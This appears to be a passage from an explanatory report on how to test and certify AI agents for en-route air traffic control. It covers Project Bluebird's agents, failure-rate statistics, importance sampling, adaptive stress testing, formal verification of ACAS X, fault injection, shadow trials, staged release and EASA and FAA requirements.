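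| Explanation | Removing the named aircraft changes at least nine of the ten clearances, and removing others changes at most one. Controllers accept at least 90% of the sound clearances and reject at least 80% of the faulty ones |
| Takeover | The alert identifies both aircraft and the missing level. The controller's clearance goes out in time, the agent sends those two aircraft nothing more until the controller returns them, and separation stays ensured for all the others. If nobody answers, the agent calls a second person after 15 seconds and starts its fallback with 115 seconds left |

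The limit on needless queries matters because an agent that questioned every readback would catch every incorrect one but also block the frequency. The takeover result would reflect how the agent, its display and the controller perform together, so several controllers should take part, including some with little experience of the agent.

### Would a pass predict behaviour elsewhere?

A trainee who passes Area Basic moves on to more advanced training, and only later qualifies on a real sector. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers treat even this qualification as a baseline. With a newly qualified colleague, they control more cautiously and make their intentions more explicit, and they use more shortcuts with people whose style they know well.

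An examination of a human trainee can be short because human skills tend to go together. A trainee who plans well in Medway will probably plan well in another sector, and one who has never dealt with a failed transponder will probably still think of asking the crew for the aircraft's level. Examiners cannot assume the same of software. Hawk earned a satisfactory grade for planning although, as Procter and colleagues note, it plans only its next clearance. In those exercises its rules moved aircraft into good positions early, but they might not do so where the routes cross differently.

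The case study imagines that an agent that learned by trial and error has passed the examination and now advises a controller in live traffic. The agent trained on complete data, but radar and flight plan data can arrive late or with gaps, and both the agent and the controller might fail to detect this. No learning agent has taken the examination in the published rounds.

NATS also does not yet know how well performance in its simulator predicts whether human applicants will succeed. It assessed applicants in autumn 2025 with a version called BLADE, and NATS (2026) expects the outcome to become clearer once they have completed training and started work. The applicants received feedback between runs, and assessors watched how they adapted, according to NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026). In Hawk's case, the developers adapted after it failed in January.

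Live traffic would be a stronger test. Karp and Iannotta reported in Aerospace America that Bluebird planned a "shadow" trial for 2026. An agent would receive live data from the London Area Control Centre but send its instructions only to simulated aircraft, and the researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled a sector above London while human controllers handled the one above it. The Alan Turing Institute called the results promising.

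Keane and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the project had recently gained access to live data, but they still described the shadow trial as an aim. Two months later, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) mentioned awards and continuing research, but no trial. By early December, the partners appear to have published no results from a third examination round or a shadow trial. Mallard has tried only a small subset of the exercises. Other researchers can now test their own agents on Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of the simulator.

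A shadow trial would show how an agent handles real data, but its clearances would be hard to compare with a controller's. If the agent turns an aircraft that the controller climbs, the simulated and real traffic soon differ, and the agent and controller are then solving different problems. Resetting the simulation to the real traffic every few minutes would make the comparison fairer, but the agent would then never have to deal with the consequences of its own clearances.

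## Testing for rare failures before the system takes over

An agent can get through the 90-minute trainee examination without a loss of separation and still be dangerous. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour, and no failure affects the chance of the next. The probability of a clean run of T hours is then e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when

λ = (ln 20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If an agent runs for T hours without a failure, statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on its hourly failure rate, because an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in that time more than 95% of the time. After 1.5 hours without a failure, the bound is two failures an hour. To rule out a rate above one failure every 25 hours with the same confidence, examiners would need 75 hours without a failure, or 150 half-hour runs.

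### How many clean hours a safety target requires

When ICAO prepared for airliners to fly only 1,000 feet apart at high cruising levels, it set a target of at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from loss of vertical separation. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets this target would take

3/(5 × 10⁻⁹) = 600 million

flight hours without such an accident. Jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year worldwide, as Katz, Moss and colleagues note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), so this is about eight years of the whole world's jet traffic. They put the present rate for jet airliners at roughly one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Showing that an agent is at least that safe would take nearly 2 billion.

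The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that the test hours resemble the traffic the agent will face, and that nobody overlooks a failure. It also allots the whole target to the agent, although ICAO's figure covers every cause, including pilots' mistakes. If the agent could use only a tenth of the target, the test would take ten times as long. The least realistic assumption is that the software never changes, because strictly every update restarts the count of test hours.

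With 15 aircraft in a sector, 600 million flight hours are 40 million sector hours, which a thousand copies of Project Bluebird's simulator could run in 33 days. But the results would apply to real traffic only as far as the simulator is accurate. A simulator error too small to matter in ordinary traffic could hide a failure that occurs once in a billion hours, or produce one that would not occur in reality.

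Testers can also count a milder, more frequent event. Developers of collision avoidance systems use the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues put the chance that such an event is an actual collision at less than one in ten. If it is one in ten, 60 million flight hours without a near mid-air collision would be enough.

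### Why ordinary traffic is the wrong sample

Most hours of traffic are easy, so testing in ordinary traffic can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent fails only in thunderstorms, on average once every 10 storm hours, and storms affect 1% of hours. It has a 90% chance of showing no failures in 100 randomly chosen hours of traffic, but only a 5% chance in 30 hours of storms. Testing each difficult condition separately therefore finds this weakness much sooner, but only if the testers think to include storms.

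Importance sampling does the same thing systematically. The simulator produces dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. For N simulated runs, the estimated failure probability is

(1/N) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail,

where p is the real probability of the conditions in run i and q is their probability in the simulation. Suppose a crew fails to respond for two minutes once in 10,000 clearances. Testers make this happen in half of 1,000 runs, and 50 of those runs end in a loss of separation. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000. Seeing 50 failures by sampling at the natural rate would take about 5 million runs.

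The answer still depends on p, the model of how real traffic behaves. For American collision avoidance work, researchers fitted such a model to nine months of radar tracks. One part generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and another simulates their motion second by second. The model preserves relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

An agent that controls traffic complicates this approach, because human controllers shaped the recorded tracks. Their habits determine how often one aircraft climbs towards another and how much room controllers leave between the two. An agent that directs traffic differently would create different encounters, including some that almost never appear in the radar data. Testers would have to let the agent control long stretches of simulated traffic and collect the encounters it produces.

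### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly. A search program runs the simulation and chooses the disturbances at each step, such as a slow pilot, a sensor error or a gust of wind. It tries to find the most probable sequence of disturbances a₁, …, aₙ that ends in failure:

maximise Σ log P(aₜ | sₜ), subject to sₙ ∈ F,

where sₜ is the state of the traffic at step t and F is the set of failures. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The search uses reinforcement learning, so it learns from each run which disturbances bring the system closer to failure.

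In this example, the agent clears an aircraft to climb to 35,000 feet and plans to turn it a minute later. The table's blocked-call rate of roughly 2% comes from the Kansas City recordings, and the other probabilities are assumptions.

| Disturbances | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Separation lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first call is blocked | 0.02 | −3.9 | No, a second call is in time |
| The first call is blocked, and the crew responds slowly to the second | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | −6.9 | Yes |
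| The radio fails for several minutes | 0.00001 | −11.5 | Yes |

The search should return the second row. A tester working by hand might try only the complete radio failure, which is more dramatic but a hundred times less likely.

The method was first put to major use on ACAS X, the FAA-backed successor to TCAS. TCAS follows hand-written rules, while ACAS X uses a large table that scores every advisory in every situation, and issues the one with the best score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how members of the validation team searched FAA prototypes for the most likely near mid-air collisions involving two or three aircraft. They also compared the prototypes with TCAS, and reported the results to the developers while the design could still change.

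The simulator's detailed models of sensors, aircraft and pilots would have been awkward to control one by one, so the search instead chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. This lets testers treat the simulator as a closed box. However, neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot slightly adjust a sequence that nearly caused a failure.

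Katz and colleagues report that researchers have since applied the method to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models. Their list does not include an agent that separates en-route traffic. For such an agent, a loss of ensured separation would be a better definition of failure than a near mid-air collision, which a collision avoidance system might prevent, hiding the agent's mistake. Searching for the most likely loss of ensured separation would also find faults earlier. Another useful search would look for the most likely loss of separation with no alert beforehand, since a supervisor has the least chance of preventing it.

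The total risk includes every possible failure, not only the most likely one. One failure sequence with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds less risk than 50 different sequences with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, which together have a probability of 1 in 200. If a search finds no failures, that may be because it was done badly.

### What a mathematical proof covers

Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible within a model. Suppose two aircraft are in level flight, with one at the same altitude as the other or above it. Within 5 seconds of an order to climb, that aircraft's pilot starts accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity, and then climbs at 1,500 feet a minute. The aircraft gains 39 feet while accelerating and 25 feet in each second after that, so it is at least 100 feet above the other 10.6 seconds after the order. The climb therefore prevents a near mid-air collision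 in every such encounter with 11 seconds or more to go, whereas a simulation could only test a sample of them.

A pilot who takes 10 seconds to respond needs 15.6 seconds in total. The proof no longer applies in that case, though this doesn't make it wrong. In the European radar data, pilots had followed only 55% of advisories after 8 seconds, even with an allowance for reaction time, so the proof's assumption about the pilot often fails.

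Choosing what to prove is also harder than it looks. Katz and colleagues show that a simplified version of the ACAS X calculation does not always issue an advisory when a collision is imminent. In the last moments, when neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision, the best-rated action in the table is to do nothing, because an advisory carries a penalty and would not help. A program verifying the seemingly obvious requirement that the system always issue an advisory before an imminent collision would report this as a counterexample. Engineers would then have to decide whether a pilot in that situation should see an empty display, a question of transparency that the proof cannot settle.

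The model behind the vertical version of ACAS X describes an encounter with five quantities: the difference in height, the two vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. This keeps the table small enough to compute, but it reduces all horizontal movement, including turns, to that single time. A proof about the table also does not cover a faulty altitude report, a third aircraft or a mistake in installing the software.

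Researchers later compressed the table into neural networks, which became one of the first test cases for programs that verify such networks. These programs can check, for example, that the network always gives an upward advisory when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below.

A sector with 15 aircraft has far too many states for a proof of this kind to cover everything an agent might do. Developers could more realistically try to prove narrower properties, for example that the agent never sends a clearance to an aircraft that a controller has taken over, or that a failed search always produces an alert. These properties concern the software's logic, so the proofs need no assumptions about wind or pilots.

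### Planting unresolved situations

Fault injection tests what happens when the assumptions fail. Instead of waiting for a rare fault, testers introduce it deliberately. For an agent that controls traffic, four faults would cover much of the ground:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A supervisor tells the agent to keep an aircraft at 32,000 feet just after the agent has cleared it to 35,000. The agent should notice that both instructions are live, cancel the climb and check that the crew has received the cancellation.
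- **A lost message.** A crew accepts a climb by data link, but the reply never reaches the ground. The agent should keep both the old level and the levels above it clear until it knows which the aircraft is using.
- **A false track.** A radar reflection shows an aircraft that does not exist. The agent should keep real aircraft away from it if it can do so safely, while reporting that the track has no flight plan and no transponder reply.
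- **No free level.** Other traffic occupies every level to which the agent could send two conflicting aircraft. The published description of Mallard's fallback does not cover this case.

A single pass or fail would hide the cause of a bad result. Testers can instead examine each stage separately by giving it a correct result from the stage before:

| Stage | How to test it alone | What to record |
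|---|---|---|
| Detection | Plant faults among many normal runs | Faults missed, time taken and false alarms |
| Alert content | Show controllers the alert without the traffic | Whether they can name the aircraft, the problem and the time left |
| Fallback | Trigger it directly and let nobody respond | Smallest separation and any new conflicts |
| Takeover | Give a controller a correct alert | Time to a safe clearance, and any clash with the agent's instructions |

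Normal runs are essential to measure false alarms, because an agent that raised an alert every minute would detect every fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over and catching an error, which is another reason for separate scores. Catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the person can spot it and whether an effective intervention exists. Training in fast takeovers would not help a person catch an error that does not appear on the screen.

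Separate scores also show which improvement is worth most. Suppose the agent detects 95% of faults, controllers who receive an alert take over in time in 80% of cases, and the fallback works in 90% of the rest. If these chances are independent, the whole arrangement copes with

0.95 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 93%

of faults. Raising successful takeovers to 95% would increase this only to 94.5%, but raising detection to 99% would increase it to 97%. The fallback can make up for a slow controller, while nothing makes up for a missed fault.

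The 3/T rule also works for counted trials. If an agent detects all 60 planted faults of one kind, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/60, or 5%. If that fault occurs naturally once in 10,000 hours, the agent should miss it less than once in 200,000 hours. Showing the same thing in ordinary operation would take 600,000 hours without a miss. The estimate depends on knowing accurately how often the fault occurs and on planting faults that resemble real ones.

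Accidents often involve several faults at once. At Überlingen, the visual alert was off, the telephone lines were down and one controller was covering two workstations. Twenty single faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is too many to test in every kind of traffic. A stress-testing search could look for the likeliest combination that makes both the agent and its fallback fail.

### Shadow operation

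In shadow operation, an agent receives live data and decides what it would do, but no aircraft receives its instructions. Project Bluebird's planned trial adds simulated aircraft that follow the agent's instructions. In both cases, real aircraft follow the human controller.

Shadowing a sector is a good test of how the agent handles real data, such as late radar reports, odd flight plans and mistyped clearances, which nobody has to invent. An agent that shadowed one sector around the clock for a year would accumulate 8,760 hours. If it never crashed or froze in that time, its rate of crashes and freezes would be below about one in 2,900 hours, with 95% confidence.

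The same bound would not apply to the agent's clearances. Suppose the agent would have cleared an aircraft to 35,000 feet and relied on a later turn, but the controller stops the climb at 32,000. A minute later, the aircraft is safe because of the controller, and the agent bases its next decision on the traffic as the controller left it. The agent could run this way for a year without ever having to resolve a problem it had created.

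Shadow operation also makes the agent's warnings hard to score. If the agent predicts a conflict and the controller turns one of the aircraft, nobody can observe whether the conflict would have happened. Controllers often act before an alert, so this would affect many of the most interesting cases.

A partial remedy is to copy the current traffic into a simulation whenever the agent and the controller disagree, and see what follows from the agent's choice. The simulation is most reliable at the start, before errors in the predicted climbs and descents add up. Testers could also have a second controller, who is not responsible for the traffic, watch the agent's display and check whether that person understands the agent's plans and alerts, although this would not test a real takeover.

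Operating ACAS X revealed problems even after extensive simulation. During development of the version for airliners, the team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The aircraft always had to stay safely apart, so the team could not test how the system performed near a collision. They used the flights mainly to check the simulations and find practical problems. Airline pilots then flew with the system across the United States for nine months, which showed that its traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft still needed changes. Katz and colleagues report that a trial programme similarly led the developers of TCAS to raise the height below which it stays silent.

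Such a trial is easier to justify for a collision avoidance system, which intervenes rarely and leaves the controller in charge the rest of the time. A trial of a traffic agent is informative only if the agent issues clearances continuously, so its first live trial needs tighter limits.

### Staged release with a way back

A staged release gives the agent a little authority, and more only if it performs well. EASA's proposed rules leave room for this, with scope for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes. For an en-route agent, the stages might be as follows:

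| What the agent may do | Limits | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend clearances | One sector, and the controller sends every clearance | Controllers accept too many planted errors |
| Send level changes that its simulation shows to be safe without further instructions | At most 6 aircraft and no storms. A controller can cancel any clearance | Any clearance that fails to ensure separation |
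| Control the sector at night | At most 10 aircraft, with one controller supervising and another on call | Any loss of separation, or an alert that nobody answers |

The last stage resembles EUROCONTROL's plan for ARGOS at night. The supervisor needs a warning before the sector reaches its limit on aircraft numbers. If the eleventh aircraft is due in 10 minutes, the warning has to come now, while there is time to delay that aircraft or prepare to take over.

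A single serious event is enough to stop the trial. For minor events, the threshold is a compromise between sending back an acceptable agent and missing a real decline. Suppose the operator tolerates one late handover to the next sector per 1,000 hours. If one event in 100 hours triggers a return to the previous stage, an agent that meets this standard has a 10% chance of being sent back. Requiring two events cuts that chance to 0.5%. But if an update raises the true rate to one in 50 hours, the two-event rule misses the change in 41% of 100-hour periods, compared with 14% for the one-event rule.

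The agent should also keep producing safety data after its release. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every resolution advisory, and an American monitoring programme collects these messages along with data on the surrounding traffic to find problems. A traffic agent could log every moment when separation depended on an instruction it had not yet sent. These moments are far more common than losses of separation, so tracking them would reveal a decline in safety sooner.

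A provider can go back to an earlier version of the software only if that version still works with current data and does not share the fault. NATS's backup failed in 2023 because it ran the same logic as the main system. The provider also needs enough qualified controllers to run the sector by hand. If it cuts its night staff because the agent performs well, it loses the ability to go back, even if the release plan provides for it. Regular nights without the agent would test the plan and keep controllers in practice.

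The FAA extended SMART nationwide well before the end of the evaluation period that lawmakers had expected. This shows why a release plan should state in advance what evidence each expansion requires.

### What European and American regulators require

EASA has published a good deal about the evidence it expects for AI, but its AI-specific rules are still proposals. The first, NPA 2025-07, is a notice of proposed amendment that translates the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation terms. The second will apply this general framework to particular fields of aviation. EASA has also drafted a third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance.

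| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 on air traffic management equipment | 2023 | Law, but not specific to AI |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by 10 September |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance. Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
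| Second AI proposal | Planned for 2026 | Still to come on 10 September 2026 |

The dates for the proposals come from EASA and Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) describes the existing regulations, which cover the certification of air traffic management equipment and the approval of organisations that design or produce it. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual project. The guidance can therefore have legal force for one applicant before it becomes a general rule.

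NPA 2025-07 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It deals with supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' repost of EASA's announcement. An agent that learned to control traffic by trial and error would therefore fall outside this first proposal, and Hawk's hand-written rules apparently would too. The draft concept paper covers both reinforcement learning and hand-written rules.

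EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* give the clearest outline of the evidence required. An organisation would have to define the conditions in which its system may operate and show that the training and test data represent them. It would also need to keep the two datasets independent, set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep records that investigators can trace. The system could not keep learning in use, so developers would have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. EASA also intends to limit how critical the first AI systems can be.

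In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The questions are not binding. They fit the tests described above fairly well but do not specify how many simulated hours, planted faults or practice takeovers are sufficient.

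*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system's operation into evidence about its AI component. A European industry standard, ED-324, should help, but *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) reports that speakers at the November event still treated the standard as emerging and certification as a critical hurdle. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that cooperate with people or act subject to human override.

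The FAA does not appear to have a binding equivalent. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work but creates no requirements. Ryan reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) that the two agencies said in June 2026 their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation, but this commitment does not define what an applicant must prove.

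American requirements also depend on where the software runs. The FAA has an established process for equipment on board aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, industry committees that include regulators, manufacturers, and pilots' and controllers' unions first agree on a performance standard after examining simulation results and often independent evaluations. The FAA then issues a technical standard order for manufacturers and approves the installation on each type of aircraft. The order for the airliner version of ACAS X is TSO-C219.

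A ground-based agent would be part of the FAA's own air traffic control system. It would go through the agency's internal safety management process, in which staff identify hazards, estimate their severity and likelihood, and decide how to reduce them. Outsiders may see little of the evidence from this process, as lawmakers found with SMART.

The ACAS X standard includes the decision logic itself as computer code, so simulations, stress tests and flight trials of that logic count as evidence for every manufacturer that installs it correctly. Traffic agents lack this advantage. Hawk, Falcon and Mallard each choose clearances differently, so each would need its own evidence.
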